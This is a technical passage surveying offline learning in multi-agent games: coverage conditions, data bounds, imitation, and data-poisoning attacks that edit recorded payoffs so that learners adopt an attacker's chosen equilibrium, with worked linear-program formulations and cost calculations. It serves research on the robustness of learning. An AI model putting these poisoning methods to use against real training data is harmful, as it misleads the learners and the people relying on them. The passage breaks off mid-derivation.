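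The box grows when a game has several periods, because the uncertainty in each Q value includes the uncertainty in all later ones. The lowest plausible Q value combines the lowest plausible current payoff, the lowest plausible values of the next states, and the plausible transition probabilities that put the most weight on low-value states. The highest plausible Q value is calculated the same way from the opposite extremes.

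In the game with the rich state, suppose that every payoff has a radius of 0.5. Suppose also that the chance of reaching the rich state after heads against tails is estimated at 3/4 but could be anything from 1/2 to 1. The rich state is then worth between 2.5 and 3.5, and the plain state between −0.5 and 0.5. The lowest Q value for heads against tails is −1.5 + (1/2) · 2.5 + (1/2) · (−0.5) = −0.5, and the highest is −0.5 + 3.5 = 3. The estimated Q value of 1.25 therefore has a radius of 1.75, with 0.5 from the payoffs in each of the two periods and 0.75 from the uncertain chance of reaching the rich state.

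If each payoff estimate has radius ρ, the first-period Q values in a game of H periods have radius Hρ, even if the players know the chances of every move. With 20 periods and a payoff radius of 0.1, that radius is 2. Because the radii add up, an attacker also needs more observations in the record when the game is longer.

In a Markov game, the exact set of plausible Q tables has a number of corners that grows exponentially, so Wu and colleagues replace it with the smallest box that contains it. An attack that works for the whole box also works for the exact set, but it may change the data more than necessary.

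### Which joint actions the record must contain

Coverage describes which joint actions the record contains in each state, and how often. More data help only if they cover the right joint actions. A learner without opponents needs coverage only of an optimal policy. If it is cautious, it avoids actions missing from the record, which does no harm when the record covers a good policy.

Cui and Du prove that this is not enough in a game, using two games that differ in one payoff:

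| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Player 1: down** | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

Suppose the record contains every joint action except (down, left). The only equilibrium is (up, left) if the missing payoff is 0, and (down, right) if it is 1. The record contains both, but the players could not learn from it which one is the equilibrium, even if it were infinitely long.

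Researchers measure the resulting error by the gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply while the other's strategy stayed fixed. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If both players mix half and half in this example, the gap is 0.25 in either game. No other choice gives a smaller gap in both games, so whatever method the players use, the gap is at least 0.25 in one of them.

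To recognize an equilibrium, players must know what each of them would get by deviating from it. Cui and Du therefore require unilateral coverage, which means that the record must contain every joint action, in every state, that can occur when one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. They prove that this condition is enough to learn an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions, and that no weaker condition is enough in general.

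Unilateral coverage of a pure equilibrium can require far fewer payoff entries than full coverage. In a one-shot game with ten actions per player, it requires one row and one column of the payoff matrix, or 19 of the 100 entries. Mixed equilibria require more. If each player randomizes among five of the ten actions, the record must cover 75 entries, and in matching pennies it must cover all four.

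The claim that no weaker condition suffices is about the worst case. A player who already gets the highest possible payoff needs no data on their own deviations. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives an example in which players need only enough data on rarely recorded deviations to rule them out, which is less than an accurate estimate would require. If the equilibrium makes up nearly all of the record, the rare deviations make up 1% of it, and the players want a gap of 0.01, they need on the order of ten thousand observations instead of a million.

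*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) objects that unilateral coverage is a circular condition, because checking whether the record is good enough to find the equilibrium requires already knowing the equilibrium. That is true, but players can still check their result. In Cui and Du's method, the difference between the two adjusted values is an upper limit on the gap, as long as the true game lies within the confidence radii. In the matching pennies example, the limit is 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5, so the players can tell that ten rounds are too few. The actual gap is only 0.05, but they cannot know that.

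Some records contain no payoffs, only judgments about which of two courses of play was better. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for these records, too, data on the equilibrium alone are insufficient and unilateral coverage is sufficient.

### How many observations are enough

Cui and Du summarize the quality of a record in one number, C*. For each joint action, they divide how often it would occur if one player deviated from the equilibrium by how often it occurs in the record, and C* is the largest ratio. In the example with the missing payoff, C* is infinite. If the record contained all four joint actions equally often, C* would be 4, because a deviating player can make one joint action happen every time, and each makes up a quarter of the record.

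Cui and Du's first algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to H⁵ to reach a gap of ε. A second version reduces this to H³ by estimating only the corrections to a rough first solution and by using smaller bonuses where the value of the next state varies little. The number of episodes still grows with A · B, the number of joint actions. Cui and Du attribute this factor to the possibility that the equilibrium is mixed. It disappears if the players move in turns and see each other's moves, because such games always have a pure equilibrium.

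Later in 2022, two groups independently replaced A · B with A + B for simultaneous moves. In *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022), Cui and Du calculate the bonus for a whole strategy instead of for each joint action. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), Yan, Li and colleagues keep a separate bonus for each joint action but analyze the bonuses more tightly, and no longer need to split the record. They study games without a last period, in which each period's payoffs count for γ times as much as those of the period before, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces H.

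| Method | Data needed for a gap of ε, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Cui and Du, improved version | C* · S · A · B · H³ / ε² episodes |
| *Strategy-wise Bonus* | C* · S · (A + B) · H⁴ / ε² episodes |
| Yan and colleagues | C′ · S · (A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) single observations |

S is the number of states, and C′ is a version of C* that is never larger than C*. With 100 actions per player, A · B is 10,000 and A + B is 200. Yan and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can work with less data in the worst case. In all of these results, ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times the data.

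Many strategies near a mixed equilibrium have a small gap, so a small gap doesn't mean the players have found a particular equilibrium.

### Records that show actions but no payoffs

When a record shows what skilled players did but not what they earned, learners can only imitate them. The simplest method is behavior cloning, in which learners use each action in each state as often as the recorded players did. Theorems about imitation assume that the recorded players were at an equilibrium, so learners don't have to find one themselves. Learners also don't need to see deviations within a state, but they do need to know how to respond in every state an opponent might lead them to.

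*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* illustrates the difficulty with a game of three states. In the first state, player 2 alone chooses whether the game moves to the second or the third. The second state has a payoff of 0. In the third, the players play matching pennies with one of the payoffs of 1 slightly increased, which gives player 1 a small advantage. At equilibrium player 2 therefore avoids the third state, so the record contains no play there for someone imitating player 1 to follow. Moving to the third state would be a mistake for player 2 against an expert, but it may benefit player 2 against the imitator.

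The published example needs a small correction. By showing heads half the time, the imitator earns at least 0 on average in the third state, so player 2 gains nothing by going there. If the second state gives player 1 a payoff just below the third state's equilibrium value, player 2 still avoids the third state and the argument works. How player 1 should mix depends on the size of the payoff increase, which cannot be learned from the record. When the players repeat the unseen game until the last period, the gap is at least (H − 1)/60 for some version of the game, however long the record.

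The paper's coverage number, C_max, accounts for such moves. For each policy an imitator might end up with, the opponent has a best response, which would lead to each state with some frequency if played against the recorded equilibrium policy. C_max is the largest ratio of that frequency to the state's frequency in the record. It is infinite in the three-state game. An earlier measure used only best responses to the equilibrium itself, and it stays finite in this game even though imitation fails.

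Behavior cloning needs a number of episodes proportional to C_max²/ε², and any method that relies on a fixed record needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² in the worst case. Cloning's dependence on ε is therefore optimal, but it is not known whether the extra factor of C_max is necessary. Learners can avoid the dependence on C_max if they can ask the experts what they would do in any state. In a small grid world where two players race to a goal, cloning left a gap that more data did not close, while learners who could ask the experts kept improving.

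Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, confirm that a perfect copy of the recorded behavior is an equilibrium if the experts visit every state, but can be far from one if they do not. If the experts play a dominant strategy equilibrium, a small imitation error guarantees a small gap from equilibrium, because a player's best deviation is to return to the expert's own policy, which mostly leads through states that the record covers.

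Data from similar states can also make up for missing ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, describe states and actions by features and assume that payoffs and moves depend linearly on them. Learners can then apply what they saw in one state to others with similar features, and a coverage number based on features can be small even where C_max is infinite. The features must still distinguish states that require different play. If all states had the same features, the coverage number would be as low as possible, but the linear assumption would fail in almost any interesting game.

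None of these three papers reports a poisoning attack on records without payoffs. With no payoffs to change, an attacker would have to change the recorded actions. Against behavior cloning, this would be simple in principle. If the attacker edits a record of matching pennies so that player 1 shows heads in 70% of the rounds, an imitator will show heads 70% of the time. The attacker would not need to make this behavior the only equilibrium of a game, because the imitator never solves a game.

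## Poisoning the record to install a pure equilibrium

After an attacker edits the record, the players could solve any game in their plausible set, and the attacker cannot choose which. Wu and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the target is the unique equilibrium of every game in that set. They define the unique Nash set as all games whose only Nash equilibrium is the target. The attacker looks for the smallest edits that bring the whole plausible set inside the unique Nash set.

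Wu and colleagues have published two attacks of this kind. The 2023 attack, called the dominance attack below, makes the target a dominant strategy equilibrium and works for any number of players. The 2024 attack, called the Nash attack, makes the target the only Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Both install only pure targets, because a plausible set with any width does not fit inside the unique Nash set of a mixed target.

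### Turning the condition into a linear program

If the target is row i\* and column j\* of player 1's payoff matrix R, the earlier condition that each player must strictly lose by deviating from it alone becomes

R(i, j\*) < R(i\*, j\*) < R(i\*, j) for every other row i and every other column j

Wu and colleagues print these inequalities the other way round, but their examples follow the version above, as does the appendix of Wu's dissertation.

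Players who allow for errors in their estimates may consider any payoff within the confidence radius ρ, so the attacker has to plan for the worst case. With R̂ for the averages in the edited record and ι for the margin, the conditions become

R̂(i\*, j\*) − ρ(i\*, j\*) ≥ R̂(i, j\*) + ρ(i, j\*) + ι

R̂(i\*, j\*) + ρ(i\*, j\*) ≤ R̂(i\*, j) − ρ(i\*, j) − ι

The plausible set contains infinitely many games, but each inequality has a single worst case, so the attacker needs only one inequality per alternative action.

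These constraints are linear in the recorded payoffs because an average is a sum divided by a count, and editing payoffs changes neither the counts nor the radii, which depend on the counts. The attacker's objective, the sum of absolute changes, becomes linear if the attacker adds one unknown per payoff and requires it to be at least as large as the change in either direction. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

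The ten rounds of matching pennies from the earlier example show what the program does. The averages were 0.9 for heads against heads, −0.5 for heads against tails and −1.1 for tails against heads, with radii of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Suppose payoffs lie between −3 and 3, the margin is 0.1, and the target is for both players to show heads.

Player 1's inequality requires the average for heads against heads to exceed that for tails against heads by at least 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the difference is already 2. Player 2's inequality requires the average for heads against tails to exceed that for heads against heads by at least 0.5 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.6, but it is 1.4 lower, so the attacker has to close a gap of 3. The record has only one round of heads against tails, so the smallest attack changes only that payoff, from −0.5 to 2.5. If the players used plain averages, changing it to 1 would be enough,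 which is half as large a change.

Now suppose that the record had 100 rounds of heads against tails, still averaging −0.5, so the radius was 0.1. The gap shrinks to 2.1, but closing it by raising that average would take a total change of 210 across the 100 rounds. The program instead lowers the average for heads against heads by 2.1, to −1.2. To keep player 1 preferring heads, it also lowers the average for tails against heads by 1.2, to −2.3. Each of these two averages comes from four rounds, so the total change is 13.2. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the extra change a long record would require if the extra rounds are all of one joint action.

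The cost depends on how far each average moves, not on which rounds the attacker edits. Raising the average of 100 payoffs by 0.1 has a cost of 10 whether the attacker raises all of them by 0.1 or ten of them by 1. Wu and colleagues also allow other convex costs, and say the problem stays convex if the attacker can change only a limited number of entries. This is true if the set of entries the attacker can change is fixed in advance. If the attacker may choose any 50 of 1,000 entries, for example, the problem is no longer convex and can become much harder.

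### Markov games, and edits to anything but payoffs

In a Markov game, the attacker must satisfy these inequalities for the Q table of every state and period. Computing a Q table normally requires the equilibrium values of later states, which are not linear in the payoffs. But if the attack succeeds, the target is the equilibrium in every later state, so the value there is the target's Q value. The estimated transition probabilities come from transition counts, which don't change when the attacker edits payoffs. Each Q value is then a sum of edited payoffs with known weights.

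Players may also be unsure about the probabilities of moving between states. The attacker then has to consider the least favorable probabilities, which depend on the edited payoffs. Wu and colleagues use linear programming duality to replace the search for these probabilities with extra variables and linear constraints.

Changes to recorded actions or next states do not fit this program. If the attacker relabels a round of heads against tails as heads against heads, the round's payoff moves from one average to another, which changes the count and radius for both. Whether to relabel each round is also a yes-or-no choice, not a quantity that can vary smoothly. Editing the next state changes the estimated chances of reaching each state. These chances multiply later payoffs, which the attacker may also be editing, so the constraints contain products of unknowns.

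Wu and colleagues warn that relabeling every recorded action as the target action may not work either. In the ten-round example, the record would then contain only ten rounds of heads against heads, with an average payoff of 0.02. Players who assign 0 to missing joint actions would conclude that player 2 loses 0.02 by showing heads and nothing by showing tails, so the target would not be an equilibrium.

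### Making the target dominant

The dominance attack assumes very little about the players. Wu and colleagues require only that they never choose an action that is worse than another whatever everyone else does. The game need not be zero-sum. The separation constraint is

R̂ᵢ(aᵢ\*, a₋ᵢ) − ρ(aᵢ\*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ R̂ᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ρ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + ι

where aᵢ\* is player i's target action, aᵢ is any other action of player i, and a₋ᵢ is any combination of actions by the other players. In words, the lowest plausible payoff for the target action must exceed the highest plausible payoff for any alternative by the margin, no matter what the others do. In a Markov game, Q values replace the payoffs. Players who find that the target action is dominant for them have no need to know anybody else's payoffs.

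An attacker could instead treat each player as a separate learner in an environment without opponents, and use one of the existing attacks on single learners. Wu and colleagues show with a small game why this wastes effort. Each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first action** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: second action** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

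The first action is already dominant for both players, so an attacker who wants them to choose it need not change the record if their estimates are accurate. But suppose the record has nine rounds of each joint action in which the players chose differently, and one round of each in which they chose the same. Player 1 then averages (3 + 9 · 1)/10 = 1.2 with the first action and (9 · 2 + 0)/10 = 1.8 with the second, and so does player 2. A learner who ignored the opponent would prefer the second action. An attacker who assumed the players learned this way would have to close a gap of 0.6 over ten rounds for each of them, which means changing the recorded payoffs by at least 12 in total. Those changes would achieve nothing against players who take each other's actions into account.

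### How much data the dominance attack needs

The dominance attack requires full coverage, meaning that every joint action must appear in the record in every state and period. The attacker can edit only recorded payoffs, and players may assume any value for a missing one. If they assume that a missing payoff for the target action is −b, the lowest possible, no edit to the other payoffs can make the action dominant.

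This shows that full coverage is necessary for an attack to work on every kind of player. But an attack could still fool players who use plain averages and assign 0 to missing payoffs if a single joint action were missing from the record, since the attacker can push the payoffs around it above or below 0.

Coverage alone is not enough, because the radii must also be small compared with the range of possible payoffs. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack is possible if

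ι ≤ 2b − (H + 1)ρ

for every radius ρ in the record. To see why, consider the most extreme attack, which sets each player's payoff to b whenever that player uses the target action and to −b otherwise. In a game of one period, the target action is then worth at least b − ρ and any other action at most −b + ρ. The difference is 2b − 2ρ, which must be at least ι.

With more periods, uncertainty about later payoffs adds up. At worst, following the target from the first period earns H(b − ρ) in total, while a player who deviates once might earn −b + ρ in that period and the maximum of b in each of the remaining H − 1. The difference is 2b − (H + 1)ρ. Uncertainty about moves between states does not affect this difference, since the extreme attack makes all states equally good.

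This calculation also assumes that players know no payoff exceeds b and rule out games in which one does. For players who don't rule out these games, the later payoffs could be as high as b + ρ, and H + 1 becomes 2H.

If the players use the standard radius given earlier, the condition holds once each joint action appears at least

N ≥ 4b²(H + 1)² log(H·|S|·|A|/δ) / (2b − ι)²

times in every state and period. Take payoffs between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A game with one period and four joint actions needs about 20 rounds of each. With ten periods and ten states, the requirement is about 1,205 for each joint action in each state and period. That makes 482,000 entries, or 48,200 episodes if the players visited everything equally often. Without the cap on plausible payoffs, 1,205 becomes 3,984.

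With twenty rounds, the radius is 0.94, so the players know each payoff only to within nearly half of the range from −1 to 1. They could learn almost nothing about the true game from such a record, but an attacker can edit it to make either action look dominant, because the edited payoffs can be as extreme as the range allows.

Wu's dissertation connects this result to existing learning methods by proving that the adjusted tables of Cui and Du's cautious players belong to some game in the plausible set, as long as the attacker plans for radii large enough to account for the bonuses. An attack on the whole plausible set then works on all such players. However, the bonuses in Wu's example are proportional to H, whereas the standard radius grows with H only through the logarithm. An attacker who wants to be sure of defeating such players in a long game therefore needs considerably more data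 than the formula for N suggests.

### What dominance costs

Wu and colleagues define a dominance gap for each player and each combination of actions by the others. The gap is the amount by which the attacker would have to raise the target action's average to satisfy the separation constraint, or zero if the constraint already holds. If every joint action appears N times and the attacker can close every gap without exceeding b, the minimum cost is N times the sum of the gaps. If the counts differ, the minimum cost lies between that sum times the smallest count and that sum times the largest.

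No successful attack needs to cost more than

N · H · |S| · n · Aⁿ · 2b

where N is now the largest count, n is the number of players and A is the number of actions each of them has. The formula comes from changing every payoff of every player by the full range of 2b. At the other end, the cost is zero if the target is already dominant in every plausible game.

The upper limit is not far from what some records require. Suppose that in the original record every player always earned −b with the target action and b with any other. For this record, with H periods and moves between states that do not depend on what the players do, Wu and colleagues show that the cost is at least

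N · H · |S| · n · Aⁿ⁻¹ · (2b + 2ρ + ι)

The cost grows exponentially with the number of players. In a game with one state, one period, two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1, the cost is at least 8 for two players and 10,240 for ten if each joint action is recorded once, ignoring the small terms for ρ and ι. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of times each joint action is recorded.

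Most of that growth comes from the length of the record. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and the record has to contain all of them. The minimum of 10,240 is an average change of 1 per recorded payoff, the same as for two players. An attacker with many victims therefore has far more payoffs to edit, but the edits don't need to be larger on average.

Costs can also be high when the payoffs in the record are random. Wu estimates that if each payoff is drawn uniformly at random between −b and b, the expected cost is at least n · Aⁿ⁻¹ · b/6 for one round of each joint action. This estimate is too low by a factor of two, because the average distance between two such draws is 2b/3, not b/3. Even with only two actions per player, the expected cost is at least n · Aⁿ⁻¹ · b/3.

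As in game modification, the attacker can sometimes save money in a Markov game by editing payoffs in later periods. The only lower bound on the attack's cost that holds for every Markov game is therefore the cost of attacking the last period alone.

Uncertainty about moves between states can take this option away. If the record has too little data to rule out that all next states are equally likely whatever the players do, the plausible set includes a game in which no action affects the future. In that game, only the immediate payoff can make an action dominant, so the attacker must make the target dominant in each period separately. Wu and colleagues show that the total attack cost is then at least the sum of the costs for the individual periods.

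### Installing a unique Nash equilibrium

The Nash attack only requires each player's target action to be the best reply to the other player's target action, not to every action the other player might take. The attacker therefore needs data only on joint actions in which at least one player follows the target, which form one row and one column of the payoff matrix. All other entries can have any values or be missing from the record.

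This is the same pattern of coverage that Cui and Du require for learning from unpoisoned data, but centered on the target instead of the true equilibrium. The difference can favor the attacker. In their earlier example, players could not find the equilibrium without the payoff for down against left.

Suppose an attacker wants player 1 to choose up and player 2 to choose right, which pays 0.5. The attacker can raise the recorded payoff for up against left from 0.25 to just over 0.5 and lower the one for down against right from 0.75 to just under 0.5. The target is then the only equilibrium, whatever the payoff for down against left, which is missing from the record. If the record contains each of the other three joint actions once, the changes add up to a little more than 0.5.

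Wu and colleagues prove that the attack is possible if the record has this coverage and every radius satisfies

ρ ≤ (b − ι) / (4H)

The proof uses one set of payoffs that works in every state and period. The target entry is 0, the other entries in its row are b, and the other entries in its column are −b.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and these payoffs still work with radii twice as large. In the first period, the target's Q value lies between −Hρ and Hρ, and player 1's alternatives are worth at most −b + Hρ. The target therefore beats them by at least the margin ι when b − 2Hρ ≥ ι, that is, when ρ ≤ (b − ι)/(2H). The calculation for player 2 is the same with the signs reversed.

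Even so, the Nash attack needs smaller radii than the dominance attack. As in game modification, the loss an attacker can impose on both players for deviating is at most b in a zero-sum game, and at most 2b when the attacker can edit each player's payoffs separately.

The table gives the number of rounds that each covered joint action needs, with payoffs between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

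| Game | Dominance attack | Nash attack, published condition | Nash attack, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One period, two actions per player** | 20 | 347 | 87 |
| **Ten periods, ten states, two actions per player** | 1,205 | 71,010 | 17,753 |
| **One period, 100 actions per player** | 55 | 965 | 242 |

The Nash attack needs fewer data points than the dominance attack in large games, as the dissertation describes, but not in small ones. With 100 actions per player, the dominance attack needs 55 rounds of each of 10,000 joint actions, or 550,000 in total. The Nash attack needs data on only 199 joint actions, for a total of about 192,000 rounds under the published condition and 48,000 with the larger radii. With two actions per player, the Nash attack needs data on three of the four joint actions, but several times as much on each as the dominance attack.

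### The two experiments

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues poison a record of rock-paper-scissors so that both players choose rock. The record contains one round of each joint action in which at least one player chose rock, and the players use plain averages. In the original record, rock against paper pays player 1 −1, and paper against rock pays 1. With a margin of 0.01, the linear program changes these two payoffs to 0.01 and −0.01:

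| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Paper** | −0.01 | no data | no data |
| **Scissors** | −1 | no data | no data |

Rock now narrowly beats paper, and neither player wants to switch. The attack cost is 2.02, compared with 4 for the fixed payoffs from the proof, which would reverse both results completely, to 1 and −1. The dominance attack is not possible because four joint actions are missing.

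The second experiment uses matching pennies with random payoffs. Player 1 receives a random amount between 0 and 1 if the coins match and between −1 and 0 if they differ, and the attacker wants both players to show heads. Wu and colleagues report these average costs:

| Rounds of each joint action | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash attack** | 1.06 | 9.09 | 99.47 |
| **Fixed payoffs** | 2.12 | 16.08 | 250.46 |
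| **Dominance attack** | 2.06 | 18.31 | 198.38 |

On average, heads against heads pays 0.5 and heads against tails pays −0.5, so the attacker in the Nash attack has to close a gap of 1 in every round, plus the margin. Using the fixed payoffs should cost about 2.5 per round on average, which agrees with the result for 100 rounds. For ten rounds the expected cost is 25, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 16.08.

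The dominance attack's total change to the payoffs comes out twice as large as the Nash attack's, mostly because the changes are counted differently. The dominance attack edits each player's payoffs separately and has to close a gap of about 1 for each player. The Nash attack makes one edit that affects both players, and that edit is counted once. Counting it once per player would double the Nash attack's total too.

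In games with more actions, the Nash attack requires noticeably smaller changes to the recorded payoffs than the dominance attack. If a record of rock-paper-scissors contains one round of each joint action and the margin is the same, making rock dominant requires changing the payoffs by 3.02 per player, or 6.04 in total. The Nash attack changes them by 4.04 in total. The dominance attack also leaves payoffs that no longer add up to zero, which anyone who saw both players' payoffs would notice.

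Both experiments measure how much an attacker has to change the record, not how learning programs behave after training on the edited version. The claim that the players adopt the target rests on the theorems, which assume that the players solve some game in the plausible set. The rock-paper-scissors example also sets the radii to zero, and the amounts of change reported for matching pennies are what one would expect if the radii were zero there too. Neither experiment therefore tests how much more an attacker has to change the record because the players are cautious.

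### More data make the attack possible but more expensive

That cost can be calculated for ordinary matching pennies. Suppose the averages equal the true payoffs of 1 and −1, payoffs can range from −3 to 3, the margin is 0.1, and the players use the standard radius with δ = 0.05. The cheapest Nash attack that makes both players show heads is then:

| Rounds of each joint action | Confidence radius | Total change in the averages | Attack cost |
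|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 1.78 | impossible | impossible |
| **100** | 1.26 | 5.84 | 584 |
| **1,000** | 0.40 | 2.89 | 2,894 |
| **10,000** | 0.13 | 2.35 | 23,512 |

With 50 rounds of each joint action, the radii are too wide for any edit to overcome. The attack becomes possible only at 76 rounds of each. Beyond that, more data make the players more certain, so the attacker does not have to move the averages as far. But the attacker still has to make a change of at least 2.1, the original gap of 2 plus the margin, in every round of heads against tails. For long records, the total change therefore grows almost in proportion to the amount of data.

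An attacker with a fixed budget can succeed only with records of intermediate length. With a budget of 2,000, the attack on matching pennies works if the record contains between 76 and about 650 rounds of each joint action. Below that range, the players are too uncertain for any attack to work, and above it, moving the averages far enough would exceed the budget.

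## Whether poisoned data can install a mixed equilibrium

The two attacks on finished records install only pure targets. At the end of their 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues explain that small changes in the payoffs change the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium. So if the plausible set "has non-zero volume", meaning that each payoff can vary a little independently of the others, no edit to the record can make a mixed target the only equilibrium of every game in the set. They give no proof. The claim is correct, but it does not cover every kind of player or establish how close an attacker can get to a mixed target.

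### Why exact probabilities are out of reach

With two actions per player, the proof is short. Let player 1's payoffs be a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, and let D = a − b − c + d. If the only equilibrium is mixed, the players choose their first actions with probabilities

p = (d − c)/D and q = (d − b)/D

which is the same as

p(a − b) = (1 − p)(d − c) and q(a − c) = (1 − q)(d − b)

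If a game satisfies both equations for the attacker's target, a slight increase in a, with b, c and d fixed, changes the left sides of the equations but not the right sides, so the new game has a different equilibrium. A plausible set with volume contains pairs of games that differ in this way, so it cannot lie inside the unique Nash set. Uncertainty about a single payoff is enough to make the attack fail.

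If each player mixes k actions, the actions a player mixes must have equal expected payoffs for that player. This imposes 2(k − 1) separate equations on the game's payoffs, which is two for matching pennies and eight for the five-action game with fire and water. A pure target imposes only inequalities, which every game in a box can satisfy.

How far the probabilities move depends on the stakes. Suppose the true game is matching pennies with payoffs of s and −s, and the players overestimate the payoff for heads against heads by 0.1. Both then show heads with probability 2s/(4s + 0.1) instead of 1/2:

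| Stakes s | Probability of heads | Gap in the true game |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.488 | 0.049 |
| **0.1** | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| **0.01** | 0.143 | 0.014 |

If the players underestimate the payoff by 0.1 instead, the game with the lowest stakes no longer has a mixed equilibrium. Player 1 always shows tails and player 2 always shows heads.

The gap in the last column is smallest in the game where the probabilities are furthest off, because the stakes in that game are low. An attacker who cares about the players' payoffs can therefore tolerate errors in the probabilities that would defeat an attacker who cares about their actions.

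Learners face the same difference between pure and mixed equilibria when their data is not poisoned. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that controls both players. In each round it draws a random game that fits the data so far and plays an equilibrium of that game. If the true game has a unique equilibrium, the sum of the gaps over T rounds grows like log T when that equilibrium is pure and like √T when it is mixed. This is because once the drawn game's equilibrium has the right support, it is exactly right if it is pure, but its probabilities are still slightly off if it is mixed. For matching pennies with noise of standard deviation 1, the paper's formula gives a total of about 4.5√T, or 450 after 10,000 rounds.

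In *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023), a learner identifies a pure equilibrium exactly, with high probability, from a finite number of noisy observations. The number needed depends mainly on the payoffs in the equilibrium's row and column. A learner could not identify the exact probabilities of a mixed equilibrium in this way from any finite amount of noisy data.

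### When the attacker knows the players' exact method

Wu and colleagues do not study this question further. The attacks and bounds below that have no cited source are new, derived from the conditions already given.

Players who use plain averages have a plausible set with only one game in it, so the negative result does not apply to them. The attacker edits the record after the rounds are over and can calculate every average exactly. Random noise in the payoffs is no obstacle, because the attacker can see it and correct for it. The attacker chooses new averages R that have the target as their only equilibrium and minimizes

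Σ Nᵢⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − R̂ᵢⱼ|

where Nᵢⱼ is the number of rounds of each joint action and R̂ᵢⱼ is the original average. This is game modification with a different price for each entry. If the record contains every joint action, an attacker can install the same targets as someone who rewrites the payoffs, and Relax and Perturb finds a nearly cheapest attack.

The ten rounds of matching pennies show why it matters how many rounds each average comes from. The averages were 0.9 and −0.5 in the first row and −1.1 and 1.5 in the second, which led player 1 to show heads with probability 0.65 and player 2 with probability 0.5. If the attacker wants these probabilities to be 0.6 and 0.5, the attack with the smallest total change lowers both payoffs in the tails column by 0.2, to −0.7 and 1.3. Each comes from a single round, so the changes total 0.4. Raising both averages in the heads column by 0.2 would have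 the same effect on play, but those averages come from eight rounds in all, so the changes would total 1.6.

An attacker who poisons recorded data can also get around a restriction on which payoffs are allowed. When every payoff must be −1, 0 or 1, as in the setting that Han and colleagues study, someone who publishes a two-by-two matrix has only 81 matrices to choose from. The average of 100 recorded payoffs, however, can take 201 values, so with 100 rounds of each joint action, the attacker can produce about 1.6 billion different matrices of averages using only allowed payoffs.

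An attacker can sometimes install an exact mixed equilibrium even against cautious players of Cui and Du's type, who adjust the averages by bonuses. If every joint action appears equally often, all the bonuses are equal. Shifting every average by the same amount does not change how anyone should play, so the attack on plain averages works unchanged.

With unequal counts, the attacker has to allow for the bonuses. In the ten-round record, with bonuses of 0.5 in the heads column and 1 in the tails column, player 1 solves a matrix in which the tails column has dropped by an extra 0.5. The attacker now has to raise the two payoffs in the tails column by 0.3, to −0.2 and 1.8, for a total change of 0.6. Player 1 then solves this matrix:

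| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1.6 | 0.8 |

Player 1's equilibrium probability of heads is 2.4/4 = 0.6, as the attacker wanted. Player 2's matrix has rows (1.4, 0.8) and (−0.6, 2.8), which gives player 2 a probability of 0.5.

This works only if the attacker knows the size of the bonuses. If the players use plain averages instead, the same edits lead player 1 to show heads with probability 0.725. If the attacker prepares for plain averages and the players are cautious, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.475. An attacker who leaves a large enough margin can still install a pure target despite such mistakes, but not an exact mixed target.

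If players average a random part of the record, the attacker cannot predict which rounds they will use. The attacker can solve this by giving all rounds with the same joint action the same payoff, so that any part containing every joint action has the same averages. In the ten-round record, removing the variation takes changes of 2.0, in addition to the 0.4 for moving the averages. It would also make the record suspiciously regular, since the stakes were supposed to vary.

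### How close an attacker can get

Suppose now that the attacker knows only that every game the players consider plausible has payoffs within ρ of a designed game R, and not which method the players use. The target is the only equilibrium of R, and v is the value of R. In any plausible game, player 1 can earn at most v + ρ against player 2's target strategy, and player 2 can hold player 1 to no less than v − ρ against player 1's target strategy. The two players' possible gains from deviating therefore add up to at most 2ρ, so the target is a 2ρ-approximate equilibrium of every plausible game.

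The same calculation shows how much data honest players need. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) show in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* that with 8 log(2mn/δ)/ε² observations of each joint action, the averages give an ε-approximate equilibrium with probability 1 − δ, where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions per player, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 4,060 observations of each joint action.

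This guarantee is weak for an attacker because players would lose little by following the target but might lose just as little by doing something else. In matching pennies with payoffs of 0.01 and −0.01, no pair of strategies has a gap above 0.02, so every pair satisfies a guarantee of 0.2 and the attacker cannot use it to predict play.

A stronger guarantee limits how far the players' strategies can be from the target. Let M be the bordered matrix of the designed game, and let σ be its smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which M can multiply the length of a vector. Take a plausible game whose equilibrium uses the same supports. Call player 2's strategy there q′ and the value v′, and let E contain the differences between the two games' payoffs for the supported actions. Subtracting the linear equations for the two equilibria gives

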